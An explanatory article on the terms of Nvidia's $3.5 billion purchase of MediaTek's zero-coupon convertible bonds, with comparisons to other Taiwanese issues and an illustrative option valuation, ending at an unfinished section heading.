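# The terms and market reception of Nvidia's $3.5 billion investment in MediaTek

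## What Nvidia and MediaTek announced on 31 August 2026

On 31 August 2026 Nvidia, the American company whose graphics processors (GPUs) run much of the world's AI, said that it had invested $3.5 billion in convertible bonds from MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. Nvidia bought about 90% of the $3.9 billion issue. A convertible bond is a loan to a company that the lender may exchange for the company's shares at a price fixed in advance. Nvidia will therefore get no MediaTek shares from this purchase unless it chooses to convert the bonds. On the same day MediaTek agreed to offer Nvidia's NVLink Fusion platform to customers who want AI chips of their own.

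Nvidia's past deals and headlines about it "investing in MediaTek" made it easy to miss that it was buying bonds rather than shares. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek as part of expanded AI chip partnership* (2026) points out that Nvidia regularly buys stakes in its technical partners, and that earlier in 2026 it bought $2 billion worth of shares in Marvell, a competitor of MediaTek. Nvidia loses money as soon as Marvell's share price falls, but it can hold the MediaTek bonds through a fall in MediaTek's share price and wait for repayment.

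### MediaTek's business and its move into AI chips

MediaTek was founded in 1997 and is based in Hsinchu. It designs chips and outsources their manufacturing, mainly to the Taiwanese company TSMC. According to KGI's *雙贏合作* (2026), a broker's note from the day after the announcement, consumer electronics, mostly smartphones, brought in 90% of MediaTek's revenue before it entered the AI chip business.

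In *MediaTek plans $5 billion financing for AI data-center chips*, Lee reported for Reuters on 31 July 2026 that MediaTek's mobile-chip revenue had fallen 20% in the second quarter from a year earlier. A shortage of memory chips had pushed up handset prices, and MediaTek expected the number of smartphones sold worldwide to fall by about 15% over the year. Its total revenue still rose 1.2%, to NT$152.18 billion ($4.71 billion), but net income fell 12.3%. The shares had nevertheless risen 148.6% since January, and MediaTek was the second most valuable company on the Taiwan exchange.

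Investors were paying largely for the prospect of custom AI chips. A custom AI chip, or XPU, is an AI processor designed for one customer as an alternative to a general-purpose Nvidia GPU. Many articles about the deal call these chips ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits). The usual customers are hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Google or Amazon that build their own data centers. Google's version is the tensor processing unit (TPU), which KGI treats as the core of MediaTek's AI chip business.

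MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai, said on the July earnings call that the company had developed its first custom AI chip and would start production in the fourth quarter of 2026. It expected a second to reach volume production in 2028. MediaTek forecast more than $2 billion of revenue from these chips in 2026. It estimated that its potential market in 2027 would be $80 billion and raised its target share to between 15% and 20%, or $12 billion to $16 billion. The whole company's revenue in 2025 was NT$596 billion, or about $18 billion.

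### What the companies had already built together

Nvidia and MediaTek were already partners by August 2026. 吳 (2026), in *聯發科AI大戰略結盟Nvidia打天下 盼改寫台供應鏈版圖*, traces the relationship to 2023, when the companies announced that MediaTek would build an Nvidia graphics chiplet (a small chip that shares a package with others) and Nvidia's Drive software into Dimensity Auto, its vehicle platform.

Nvidia and MediaTek next worked together on the chip for the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that Nvidia sells to AI developers. The chip, called the GB10 Grace Blackwell Superchip, joins an Nvidia GPU to a central processor, and MediaTek did part of the design and integration. In June 2026 Nvidia unveiled the RTX Spark, a chip for consumer PCs that it had also developed with MediaTek (Rooprai, *Nvidia invests $3.5 billion in MediaTek convertible bonds*, Reuters, 2026).

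Much of the August announcement extends the companies' earlier work together. NVIDIA (2026) listed AI infrastructure, local AI computing and cars as the areas of cooperation. For PCs and cars, the companies promised to "continue" their collaboration through further generations of products. The new step was in the data center, where MediaTek will adopt NVLink Fusion.

NVLink is Nvidia's high-speed connection between processors, and NVLink Fusion is its platform for connecting other companies' chips to NVLink and to Nvidia's server racks. The platform includes a chiplet that connects a custom chip to the NVLink network, a direct link to Nvidia's central processors, and customized memory. A customer can concentrate on the computing part of its chip and get the rest, already tested, from Nvidia and MediaTek.

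TrendForce's *NVIDIA's First Investment in a Taiwan-Listed Firm in Spotlight* (2026) cites Forbes's explanation of why Nvidia would help customers build alternatives to its GPUs. A hyperscaler that replaces the GPUs with its own chips may still use Nvidia's links, networking and racks. 吳 argues that making phone chips taught MediaTek to fit many functions into one piece of silicon while keeping power use down, and that data-center chips now have the same power and heat problem. Broadcom and Marvell already hold strong positions in custom chips for cloud companies, but 吳 thinks access to Nvidia's platform gives MediaTek a persuasive way into that market.

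### How a convertible bond works

Nvidia has bought convertible bonds, which the holder can convert into shares. Suppose a company sells a five-year bond for $1,000. The bond pays no interest and has a conversion price of $50, so the holder may swap it for 20 shares ($1,000 divided by $50).

If the share price stands at $80 when the bond falls due, 20 shares are worth $1,600. The holder converts and is $600 ahead. If the share price stands at $30, the same 20 shares are worth only $600, so the holder leaves the option alone and takes the $1,000 back. At $50 the two choices are worth the same. In short:

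value at maturity = the larger of $1,000 and (20 × share price)

The holder of a convertible gives up interest in exchange for the chance of a gain on the shares. An ordinary bond paying 4% a year, with the interest reinvested, would have turned $1,000 into about $1,217 over the five years, so a convertible holder who ends up with $1,000 has given up $217. The holder may also get back much less than $1,000, or nothing, if the company fails.

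The company pays no interest on the money it borrows, so if its shares do badly, the loan is free. If they do well, it must give shares worth $1,600 to a bondholder who paid $1,000. When the company issues new shares to do this, each existing shareholder owns a smaller percentage of it, which is called dilution. Until the bond is converted, the bondholder cannot vote at shareholders' meetings and receives no dividends.

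MediaTek's bonds pay no interest, and their initial conversion price is NT$4,513.75, 15% above the closing share price on 31 August. 林 (2026), in *輝達砸千億認購海外可轉債！聯發科開盤股價一字鎖漲停*, took these prices from the notice MediaTek filed that evening, in which the company described the bonds as its first overseas unsecured convertible issue. "Unsecured" means that MediaTek has pledged no particular assets to guarantee repayment.

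### The timeline

- **31 July 2026.** MediaTek says that its board has approved a "discretionary financing budget" of $5 billion.
- **31 August 2026.** MediaTek prices the bonds, which means that it fixes their terms. The two companies announce their wider cooperation.
- **8 September 2026.** Date set for the issue of the bonds and for their listing on the Singapore Exchange.
- **About 9 December 2026.** Probable first day on which holders may convert.
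- **8 September 2031.** The bonds mature, and MediaTek repays any that are still outstanding.

According to Lee's report, MediaTek's board approved a budget in July for raising up to $5 billion. Tsai called the budget a "flexible framework" that would give MediaTek options "when needed", and linked it to the growth of data centers. KGI describes the same $5 billion as capital expenditure, but permission to raise money does not oblige a company to spend it on plant and equipment. If the whole issue counts against the budget, MediaTek used 78% of it within about a month and has $1.1 billion left.

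The September and 2031 dates come from 황 (2026), in *엔비디아-미디어텍 35억달러 동맹 ② '신의 한 수' 두 배 랠리 예고*, a Korean article published four days before the issue date. TrendForce gives the same September date for the Singapore listing. Nvidia said on 31 August that it "has also invested" the money, but the bonds did not yet exist and Nvidia had only agreed to buy them. By early November, Liu (2026), in *MediaTek targets global AI leadership as Nvidia invests US$3.5 billion*, treated the purchases by Nvidia and Alphabet, Google's parent company, as done.

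The December date is less certain because it is inferred from the terms of another company's bonds. According to AI News' *[Gigabyte] Announcement of Pricing for the 5th Overseas Unsecured Convertible Bonds* (2026), a machine-written summary, holders of overseas convertible bonds from the Taiwanese computer maker Gigabyte may convert them from the day after three months have passed. If MediaTek's bonds follow the same rule, Nvidia could convert from 9 December, but it would not have to do so then or later.

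### Who bought the bonds

MediaTek said the buyers were Nvidia, Alphabet and large international investors that it did not identify. TrendForce puts Nvidia's order at 17,500 units, or $200,000 per unit. Alphabet's amount is undisclosed, but it can be at most about $400 million, because that is all Nvidia's $3.5 billion purchase left for Alphabet and the other investors.

Alphabet's participation matters more than its money because Google is the customer for the TPU work. Amin Vahdat, Google's senior vice president in charge of AI and infrastructure, described the purchase as a chance to invest in an excellent company, according to 台灣大紀元's *認購聯發科可轉債 Google副總裁：投資優秀公司機會*. *輝達豪砸1100億「投資聯發科」 3大領域將深度合作* (趙, 2026) reports that MediaTek presented the list of buyers as a sign of confidence in its plan to move from single AI chips to rack-sized computing systems. MediaTek would be expected to describe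 the buyers this way, since it had just sold $3.9 billion of bonds.

MediaTek said it would use the money to buy materials in foreign currency. KGI expects most of it to go toward securing supplies, especially of substrates, the layers that connect a chip to its circuit board. It thinks MediaTek is preparing for mass production of Google's TPUs between 2027 and 2029. If KGI is right, Nvidia's loan will help MediaTek make a rival to Nvidia's own GPUs.

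### The "largest" and the "first"

MediaTek said its US$3.9 billion bond was the largest overseas convertible bond ever issued in Taiwan's capital market, according to Liu (2026) in *Nvidia takes US$3.5 billion of MediaTek's record US$3.9 billion convertible bond*. Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia invests US$3.5B in MediaTek's record US$3.9B bond offering* (2026) also called it a record.

On 6 October 2026, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer UMC announced convertible bonds worth $1.8 billion, less than half of MediaTek's total (*聯華電子宣布18億美元海外可轉換公司債完成訂價*, 2026). UMC claimed a narrower record, for the largest Taiwanese issue to offer two sets of convertible bonds at the same time.

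The $3.9 billion total is a poor measure of general demand for MediaTek's bonds, because Nvidia, a business partner, bought nine-tenths of them. Other investors may have wanted far more than they got, but the $400 million they bought was less than Gigabyte's entire $500 million issue. UMC, by contrast, reported orders for about five times the bonds it had to sell, from long-term investors and hedge-fund-style buyers around the world.

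The claim that the purchase was a first for Nvidia came from Taiwanese media. 黃 (2026), in *輝達豪撒千億力挺、聯發科開盤即漲停鎖死！ 黃仁勳這次看上什麼？*, called it Nvidia's first investment in a company listed in Taiwan. So did 吳 and the newspaper Commercial Times, which TrendForce cites. 趙 wrote more cautiously of Nvidia's first large investment in a Taiwanese company, which allows for earlier, smaller ones. Nvidia and MediaTek made neither claim in their joint announcement. Even if the broader claim is correct, Nvidia's first investment in a Taiwan-listed company was a loan with an option on the company's shares.

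## Reading the terms of the bonds

MediaTek filed the main terms of the bonds with the Taiwan Stock Exchange on the evening of its joint press release with Nvidia, and 林 reported them the next morning. The press release itself omitted the terms, and some early reports concluded that they were undisclosed. English-language coverage was patchier. Focus Taiwan gave the amounts on 1 September but no coupon (the regular interest a bond pays), maturity or conversion price. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia invests US$3.5B in MediaTek convertible bonds* (2026) went straight from the amount to investors' worries about circular financing, in which a supplier funds companies that then spend money on its products. How far that worry applies depends partly on how generous the loan is, which readers cannot judge from the amount alone.

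林 and TrendForce give a single conversion price for the whole $3.9 billion, so Nvidia's bonds convert at the same price as those held by Alphabet and the unnamed investors. Any special right for Nvidia would have to come from a separate contract.

### Face value and security

Nvidia's 17,500 units cost $200,000 each. Gigabyte's bonds also have a face value of $200,000, according to Washinmura's *GIGABYTE Completes Pricing for 5th Overseas Unsecured Convertible Bond* (2026), a machine-written summary of that company's pricing notice. If MediaTek used the same face value, Nvidia is paying face value for its bonds, and the issue would consist of 19,500 bonds, including 2,000 for other investors.

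The bonds are unsecured, so if MediaTek went bankrupt, Nvidia would rank alongside other ordinary lenders and ahead of shareholders for repayment. Nvidia gives up little by accepting this, because MediaTek had NT$247.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025 and only about NT$11 billion of borrowings, according to KGI. The bonds add roughly NT$123 billion of debt, equal to about half of those holdings.

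### Interest, repayment and maturity

The bonds have a zero coupon. If MediaTek had borrowed the $3.9 billion at 4%, it would pay $156 million a year in interest, including $140 million to Nvidia.

A bond with a zero coupon can still earn a return if the company promises to repay more than it borrowed. The yield to maturity is the annual return on a bond held to the end, counting interest and any difference between the purchase price and the repayment. Gigabyte's bonds have a 0% coupon but a 2.25% annual yield, compounded twice a year. An investor who pays $200,000 for one and never converts it gets back about $223,700 after five years.

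The reported terms suggest that MediaTek will repay only the face value of its bonds, which would make the yield 0%. But 林, TrendForce and KGI do not give the repayment amount. Under Gigabyte's formula, Nvidia would receive about $3.91 billion in 2031 instead of $3.5 billion.

The bonds mature in September 2031, but one news aggregator gave the date as 2027. If they matured in 2027, MediaTek would have to pay $3.9 billion within a year, and Nvidia would have one year instead of five for the shares to rise above the conversion price.

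### The conversion price

The conversion price of NT$4,513.75 is 115% of NT$3,925, the closing share price on 31 August. A higher conversion price favors MediaTek over Nvidia, because MediaTek gives up fewer shares for each dollar it borrowed. The 15% gap between the two prices, called the conversion premium, is therefore a rough measure of how well MediaTek negotiated.

The starting price of NT$3,925 was favorable to Nvidia because MediaTek announced the deal after the market had closed, so the price did not reflect the news. The shares closed at NT$4,315 the next day, which narrowed the gap to the conversion price to 4.6%. The conversion price is also below the 52-week high of NT$4,640 reported by KGI, so Nvidia could profit from converting without the shares reaching a new high.

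Holders may convert at any time from three months after the issue date until maturity, according to 황. This supports the December 2026 start that Gigabyte's terms suggested. Holders cannot make MediaTek issue shares during those three months, and Nvidia loses very little by waiting.

Nvidia has good reason to wait much longer than that, because until it converts it can get its money back in 2031, whereas the shares it would receive may fall. The main reason to convert early is dividends, which only shareholders receive. KGI forecasts dividends of NT$67.50 a share for 2026, rising to NT$113.84 for 2028, but even the 2028 figure is only 2.5% of the conversion price.

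### The exchange rate

Nvidia lends US dollars, but MediaTek's shares trade in Taiwan dollars. (Some reports, including Financial News' *NVIDIA to Invest 4.7 Trillion Won in Taiwan's MediaTek* (2026), call the bonds "euro convertible bonds". This is an old market term for bonds sold outside the issuer's home country and has nothing to do with the euro.) The terms therefore need an exchange rate for working out how many shares a bond is worth:

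shares per bond = face value in US dollars × fixed exchange rate ÷ conversion price

MiTAC, a Taiwanese computer maker, fixed the exchange rate for its convertible bonds at NT$31.437 to the dollar in May 2026, according to Washinmura's *Announcement on the Pricing of the Company's First Overseas Unsecured Convertible Bonds* (2026). The press reports do not give MediaTek's rate, but it can be estimated. TrendForce cites a maximum dilution of 1.67% and KGI counts 1,605 million existing shares, so full conversion would create about 27.3 million new ones. This implies a rate of roughly NT$31.5 to the dollar, close to the market rate at the time. A $200,000 bond would convert into just under 1,400 shares.

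Because the rate is fixed, Nvidia carries a currency risk on the shares. If the Taiwan dollar weakens, each MediaTek share is worth less in US dollars, and Nvidia gets no extra shares to make up for it.

The repayment may carry the same risk. UMC and the electronics distributor WT Microelectronics (2026) both sold bonds that are linked to the Taiwan dollar but settled in US dollars. The company converts the face value into Taiwan dollars at a fixed rate, then repays whatever that sum is worth in US dollars at maturity. If MediaTek's bonds worked this way and the exchange rate moved from 31.5 to 35 Taiwan dollars per US dollar, Nvidia would get back $3.15 billion of its $3.5 billion. If the Taiwan dollar strengthened, Nvidia would get back more than it lent. The coverage of MediaTek's bonds does not mention such a link, but the practice is common enough in Taiwan that it cannot be ruled out.

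### Use of the money

MediaTek's stated purpose, buying materials in foreign currency, is standard wording in Taiwanese bond issues. Gigabyte and WT Microelectronics gave the same reason. So did Hon Hai, also known as Foxconn, when its board approved an issue of up to $1.5 billion in May, according to Washinmura's *Board of Directors resolves to issue the first unsecured overseas convertible bonds* (2026). Borrowing in US dollars makes sense for a company that pays many suppliers in dollars, since it doesn't have to exchange currency. But the wording does not commit MediaTek to any particular supplier or product.

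KGI's forecasts suggest that MediaTek needs the money. A chip designer must pay for wafers, substrates and packaging well before its customer pays for the finished chips, and MediaTek was about to start producing its first custom AI chip when it sold the bonds. KGI expects MediaTek's inventories to grow from NT$67.2 billion at the end of 2025 to NT$144.7 billion a year later, and to NT$486.8 billion by the end of 2028. In 2026 alone, it expects inventories, unpaid customer bills and similar items to absorb NT$113 billion of cash, only slightly less than the bonds bring in.

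Financial News gives a broader purpose, reporting that Rick Tsai said the funds would go to research and development as well as the supply chain. The two accounts are compatible, because MediaTek can spend cash it no longer needs for materials on research. For the same reason, outsiders will have trouble tracing what Nvidia's $3.5 billion paid for.

### Clauses missing from the press coverage

The reports by 林, TrendForce, 황 and KGI do not cover several other clauses that could change the bonds' value. The omission does not suggest secrecy, because companies usually set out such clauses in the full offering document and journalists seldom report them.

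**Early repayment by MediaTek.** Many companies keep the right to repay a convertible early once their shares have risen a long way. For example, Silicon Motion (2026), a Nasdaq-listed chip designer, sold convertible notes in August 2026. It may repay them from 20 August 2029 if its share price has been at least 130% of the conversion price for a set period. It may also repay them after certain tax changes.

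The purpose is to push holders into converting. A holder who can choose between the face value in cash and shares worth 130% of it will take the shares, and the company's debt disappears. If MediaTek's bonds had the same threshold, the company could force this choice on Nvidia once MediaTek's shares reached about NT$5,868. Nvidia would keep its gain up to that point but lose the protection of the loan for the remaining years.

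Some convertibles let the holder demand repayment on a set date before maturity, often after two or three years. Such a right would help Nvidia if MediaTek's shares did badly, because Nvidia could take back money it was lending at 0% and put it to better use. MediaTek would have to keep cash ready for that date.

**Adjustment of the conversion price.** TrendForce calls NT$4,513.75 the "initial" conversion price, which implies that it can change. Adjustments normally protect the holder when a company splits its shares or issues new ones cheaply. If MediaTek split each share into two, the conversion price would have to halve to NT$2,256.88 to leave Nvidia no worse off. The treatment of cash dividends is harder to guess, because some issuers lower the conversion price for every dividend and others only for unusually large ones. The difference could matter, since KGI forecasts dividends totaling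 NT$253 a share for 2026 to 2028.

A change-of-control clause usually lets bondholders demand repayment or, for a short time, convert on better terms if another company takes over the issuer. Such a clause would matter more to Nvidia than to an ordinary investor, because without it Nvidia could end up lending $3.5 billion at no interest to a competitor that had bought MediaTek.

Nvidia may not be free to sell the bonds, even though they are listed in Singapore. Convertible bonds trade mostly between dealers and large investors, and American securities law restricts sales of unregistered bonds in the United States, as UMC warned in its own announcement. Nvidia may also have promised MediaTek that it would hold the bonds for a minimum period or limit its eventual shareholding. Such a promise would normally be in the companies' purchase agreement, and would give MediaTek some assurance that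 a large block of bonds or shares would not suddenly reach the market.

### The zero-coupon boom of 2026

MediaTek was one of many technology companies that borrowed without paying interest in 2026. Gigabyte, MiTAC, MediaTek, WT Microelectronics and UMC together sold about $7 billion of zero-coupon convertibles between May and October, and MediaTek accounted for more than half.

The *Guide to equity linked products in Asia Pacific* (2025), from the law firm Clifford Chance, links the revival of convertibles in the region partly to high interest rates and volatile markets. High rates give companies more reason to avoid paying interest. Volatile share prices make the right to convert more valuable, so investors accept less interest in exchange for it.

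An example with two shares shows why volatility has this effect. Both cost $100 today and have a conversion price of $115. The first will end at either $95 or $105, with equal chances, so the right to convert is worthless. The second will end at either $50 or $150, also with equal chances, so the bondholder has a 50% chance of gaining $35 by converting and otherwise takes repayment. Both shares have the same average final price, but only the second makes the right worth having. MediaTek's shares ranged from NT$1,145 to NT$4,640 in the year before the deal, so they are much more like the second share.

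### Comparing MediaTek's terms with other issues

A company can reward bondholders with a low conversion premium, which makes the shares cheaper to acquire, or with a high yield, which pays them in cash. A fair comparison of bonds includes both. All the bonds below have a coupon of zero.

| Bond | Priced in 2026 | Conversion premium | Yield to maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiTAC | 26 May | 11% | 2.5% |
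| Gigabyte, five years | 19 May | not reported | 2.25% |
| MediaTek, five years | 31 August | 15% | 0%, if repaid at face value |
| WT Microelectronics, nine months | 1 September | 14.56% | 0% |
| UMC, about 18 months | 6 October | 17.5% | −1.35% |
| UMC, five years | 6 October | 32.5% | −0.25% |

MediaTek did better than MiTAC on both measures, as one would expect of a much larger company. It sold its shares at a higher premium, and its terms probably promise no extra cash at maturity.

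UMC's five-year bond is the closest match, and MediaTek got worse terms. UMC's conversion premium was more than twice MediaTek's, and UMC will repay only 98.76% of the face value. UMC also noted that its conversion price was above its shares' record high. At UMC's premium, MediaTek's conversion price would have been about NT$5,201, and Nvidia would have been entitled to 13% fewer shares.

The length of the loan also matters when comparing the bonds. Holders of UMC's shorter bond have only about 18 months for the shares to rise, so they wanted a lower premium than the five-year investors did, but they also accepted a lower yield. Neither column alone is enough to tell which of the two bonds was the better buy.

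The same caution applies to WT Microelectronics, which priced its bonds one day after MediaTek. The premiums are almost identical, at 15% for MediaTek and 14.56% for WT, but Nvidia has five years to benefit from a rise in the share price and WT's bondholders have nine months. That alone makes Nvidia's right to convert worth far more. WT advertised a premium of 22.5% because it measured from the discounted price of new shares it was selling at the same time. The 14.56% figure, from DealStreetAsia's *Taiwan's WT Microelectronics raises $935m in share, bond sales*, is measured from the closing share price, as MediaTek's 15% is.

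The 15% premium is very low compared with those on American issues. Silicon Motion's premium was about 65%, and the American chip companies Amkor and ON Semiconductor sold zero-coupon convertibles at premiums of 52.5%. But the markets differ, because many buyers of American convertibles are hedge funds that also short the company's shares, so that they profit from price swings in either direction. They will pay a high premium when the shares are volatile. This strategy is generally easier with shares listed in New York than with shares listed in Taipei.

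Even the comparison with UMC has limits. The two issues were five weeks apart, and UMC's shares had risen 210% since January, so investors may have expected larger swings from UMC's shares. UMC's issue was also less than half the size and heavily oversubscribed, while MediaTek was selling nearly all of its bonds to a single buyer, Nvidia, with which it was negotiating a technology agreement. MediaTek may have accepted a lower premium to secure Nvidia as a partner, or it may have been unable to raise $3.9 billion on UMC's terms.

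## Working out Nvidia's possible ownership and the value of the bonds

If Nvidia converted all its bonds at the initial conversion price, it would own about 1.5% of MediaTek. The calculation below uses the market exchange rate at the time, because the rate in the terms has not been reported. KGI valued MediaTek at NT$6,925 billion, or $218.5 billion, on 1 September, which implies a rate of NT$31.7 to the dollar. 趙 used almost the same rate, putting Nvidia's $3.5 billion at about NT$110.8 billion.

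### From dollars to shares

At NT$31.7 to the dollar, Nvidia's $3.5 billion investment is worth NT$110.95 billion, which would convert into 24.6 million shares at the conversion price of NT$4,513.75. By the same calculation, the whole $3.9 billion issue would convert into 27.4 million shares.

The total used to calculate the ownership percentage has to include the new shares. MediaTek has 1,605 million shares now and would have about 1,632 million after full conversion.

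| Bondholder | Amount lent | New shares | Ownership after full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $3.5 billion | 24.6 million | 1.51% |
| Alphabet and all other buyers | $0.4 billion | 2.8 million | 0.17% |
| Total | $3.9 billion | 27.4 million | 1.68% |

The total is very close to the maximum dilution of 1.67% that TrendForce cites. Dividing the new shares by the old share count would give 1.71%, so the 1.67% figure is almost certainly based on a share count that includes the new shares.

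Nvidia's possible stake does not depend much on the exchange rate. It would be 1.43% at NT$30 to the dollar and 1.57% at NT$33. Alphabet's stake would be below 0.17%, since other investors also bought bonds.

Conversion would dilute existing shareholders slightly. Someone who owned 1% of MediaTek before would own 0.983% afterward. KGI forecasts earnings of NT$264.49 a share for 2028 without counting any new shares from the bonds. Spreading the same profit over 27.4 million more shares would cut that to about NT$260.

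Nvidia could have got a larger stake in MediaTek for the same money by buying shares. At the closing price of NT$3,925 on 31 August, $3.5 billion would have bought 28.3 million shares, or 1.76% of the company, assuming Nvidia could buy that many without pushing up the price. The bonds give it 13% fewer shares, but it may ask for its money back.

### Nvidia's rights before and after conversion

Until Nvidia converts the bonds into shares, it is a creditor with no votes or dividends. It could not yet convert any of them in early December 2026, according to the dates 황 gives.

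On KGI's forecasts for 2026 to 2028, 24.6 million shares would receive about NT$6.2 billion ($196 million) in dividends. Nvidia would not receive that money while it holds the bonds, unless the terms lower the conversion price to make up for dividends.

A 1.5% stake would leave Nvidia well below the main Taiwanese thresholds for large shareholders. The Securities and Exchange Act requires investors to report a holding of more than 5% in a listed company, and a foreign investor generally needs government approval for a single purchase of 10% or more. Nvidia would have had to lend about $12 billion through bonds on these terms to reach even 5%. There is also no sign of a general cap on foreign ownership, since foreigners already hold 57% of MediaTek's shares (921 million).

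Under Taiwan's Company Act, shareholders with at least 1% of a company may put a proposal to the annual meeting and nominate candidates for the board. Nvidia would reach 1% by converting about two-thirds of its bonds.

Nominating a director is much easier than electing one. Taiwanese companies use cumulative voting, which lets shareholders give all their votes to one candidate. Even so, a shareholder needs just over 10% of the votes cast to guarantee one seat on a board of nine, so Nvidia would need a lot of support from other shareholders.

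### What Nvidia receives in 2031

At maturity Nvidia will take the repayment or the shares, whichever is worth more. The figures below assume that MediaTek repays the face value, the conversion price has not changed and the exchange rate is still NT$31.7 to the dollar. The last column shows the result, before dividends, of instead spending the $3.5 billion on shares at NT$3,925.

| Share price at maturity | Value if Nvidia converts | Nvidia receives | Annual return on the bonds | Same money in shares |
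|---|---|---|---|---|
| NT$3,000 | $2.33 billion | $3.5 billion | 0% | $2.68 billion |
| NT$4,513.75 | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion | 0% | $4.03 billion |
| NT$6,000 | $4.65 billion | $4.65 billion | 5.9% | $5.35 billion |
| NT$10,000 | $7.75 billion | $7.75 billion | 17.2% | $8.92 billion |

The bonds do better than the shares only if MediaTek's share price ends below its starting level of NT$3,925. Above that level the shares do better, because $3.5 billion buys more of them at the starting price than at the conversion price. Nvidia's choice of bonds therefore makes most sense as protection against a fall in the share price.

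An ordinary loan of $3.5 billion at 4% a year, with the interest reinvested, would grow to $4.26 billion by 2031. For the bonds to match that, MediaTek's shares would have to reach NT$5,492, a rise of 40% from the 31 August close, or about 7% a year. If the shares end between NT$4,513.75 and NT$5,492, Nvidia will convert at a profit but earn less than it would have from the loan.

If MediaTek promised the same 2.25% yield as Gigabyte, the minimum Nvidia could receive would rise to $3.91 billion, and converting the bonds would make no sense if MediaTek's share price were below about NT$5,048.

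### The risk that MediaTek cannot repay

Nvidia can count on getting its $3.5 billion back only if MediaTek can repay it. On present figures that looks very likely, since MediaTek's cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025 were twice the size of the bond issue. By a rough calculation, the risk of default should have cost Nvidia little at the outset. If MediaTek had a 2% chance of failing within five years, and its lenders then recovered 40% of their money, Nvidia's expected loss would be $42 million.

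But MediaTek may be a very different company by 2031, when the bonds are due. KGI expects custom AI chips to bring in 67% of revenue in 2028. It expects MediaTek to have NT$919 billion in inventories and unpaid customer bills by the end of that year, up from NT$129 billion at the end of 2025. Each custom chip suits one customer's systems, so if a major customer canceled its orders, MediaTek could be left with chips that nobody else can use.

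The same event would also make the share price fall sharply. Nvidia would then want its money back just when MediaTek was least able to pay, so the guarantee of $3.5 billion is a little weaker than it looks in the table. But only a very large loss would put repayment in doubt. KGI forecasts that MediaTek will have NT$345 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2028, nearly three times the whole bond issue.

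### How the exchange rate changes the figures

With a fixed exchange rate in the terms, currency moves change the US dollar value of the MediaTek shares Nvidia could receive, but not their number. They also change the repayment if the bonds are linked to the Taiwan dollar as UMC's were. The table uses NT$31.7 to the US dollar as the fixed rate.

| Taiwan dollars per US dollar in 2031 | Repayment without a link | Repayment with a link | Converted shares at NT$6,000 |
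|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | $3.5 billion | $3.96 billion | $5.27 billion |
| 31.7 | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $4.65 billion |
| 35 | $3.5 billion | $3.17 billion | $4.21 billion |

The link also affects the decision to convert. Without it, a weaker Taiwan dollar would make repayment in US dollars more attractive. Nvidia would need a share price of NT$4,984 for conversion to match repayment at an exchange rate of NT$35 to the US dollar, but only NT$3,987 at NT$28. With the link, exchange-rate changes affect the repayment and the shares equally, so the break-even share price stays at NT$4,513.75.

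MediaTek faces the opposite risk, because a weaker Taiwan dollar would make repayment more expensive. Without an exchange-rate link, repaying the whole issue would cost NT$123.6 billion at NT$31.7 to the US dollar, but NT$136.5 billion at NT$35. The increase would matter less if MediaTek's sales were also in US dollars.

### What Nvidia pays for the right to convert

The cost to Nvidia of giving up interest, in today's money, is the difference between what it lends and the present value of getting the same sum back in five years:

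interest forgone = $3.5 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + y)⁵)

Here y is the annual interest rate on an ordinary loan to MediaTek. If y is 4%, a promise to pay $3.5 billion in 2031 is worth $2.88 billion today, so Nvidia gives up about $620 million.

The 4% rate is an assumption. MediaTek had little debt before this issue, and coverage of the deal gives no market yield for an ordinary five-year dollar bond from the company. Other Taiwanese issues offer only a loose guide. Gigabyte and MiTAC promised investors 2.25% and 2.5% a year plus a right to convert, so ordinary loans would presumably have cost them more. MediaTek is larger and should be able to borrow at a lower rate. At 3% Nvidia would be giving up $480 million, and at 5% about $760 million.

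### An illustration with the Black–Scholes formula

Whether $620 million is a good price depends on what the right to convert is worth. The Black–Scholes formula, the standard starting point for valuing options, gives an estimate. It takes account of the fact that the share price could end anywhere, with moderate changes more likely than extreme ones, and that the holder will convert only when it pays to do so. For each share that Nvidia could receive:

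value = A × N(d₁) − B × N(d₂)

d₁ = ln(A ÷ B) ÷ (σ√T) + σ√T ÷ 2

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

A is today's share price minus the value of the dividends Nvidia will miss. B is the present value of the conversion price. T is the number of years, and σ (sigma) is the volatility, or how widely the share's yearly returns vary. N(d) is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below d.

The result is an illustration rather than a market price, and it rests on these assumptions:

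- The share price starts at NT$3,925, the close on 31 August.
- The conversion price stays at NT$4,513.75, and Nvidia decides whether to convert only at maturity, in five years.
- The interest rate is 4% a year.
- Dividends equal 2% of the share price each year. KGI's forecasts for 2026 to 2028 range from 1.7% to 2.9% of the 31 August price.
- The exchange rate stays at NT$31.7.
- MediaTek repays the face value, does not default and has no right to repay early.
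- Volatility is constant, at either 30% or 50% a year.

On these assumptions A is NT$3,555 and B is NT$3,710.

| Volatility | Value per share | Value of Nvidia's right to convert | Value minus interest forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | NT$879 | $0.68 billion | $0.06 billion |
| 50% | NT$1,463 | $1.13 billion | $0.51 billion |

Nvidia paid a fair price for the right to convert the bonds if the volatility of MediaTek's shares is about 28%. The price is still roughly fair at 30%, but at 50% Nvidia paid little more than half of what the right was worth.

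MediaTek's recent history supports the higher figure, because its highest share price in the year to September 2026 was four times its lowest. But one year of enthusiasm about AI is a poor guide to the next five, and volatility often falls after such a run. Still, Nvidia would have overpaid only if the shares became much less volatile.

Some of the unreported terms could change the estimate by a similar amount. If the conversion price fell to compensate for every dividend, the right to convert would be worth another $180 million to $200 million. If MediaTek could repay the bonds early, the right to convert would be worth less.

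The formula also assumes that investors can trade the shares freely, which is doubtful for a holding as large as Nvidia's. An average of 6.57 million MediaTek shares traded each day in the three months before KGI's note. Nvidia's 24.6 million shares would equal nearly four days of that volume, so selling them quickly could push the price down. A hedge fund with a small holding could get closer to the theoretical value.

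The same method can value the difference between MediaTek's terms and those UMC obtained in October. If Nvidia's bonds had carried UMC's 32.5% premium and a repayment of 98.76% of face value, they would have been worth about $230 million less to Nvidia at 30% volatility, and $270 million less at 50%. These figures are a rough estimate of what MediaTek conceded to Nvidia compared with UMC's terms, and may be too high because UMC was raising less money.

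### The cost to MediaTek

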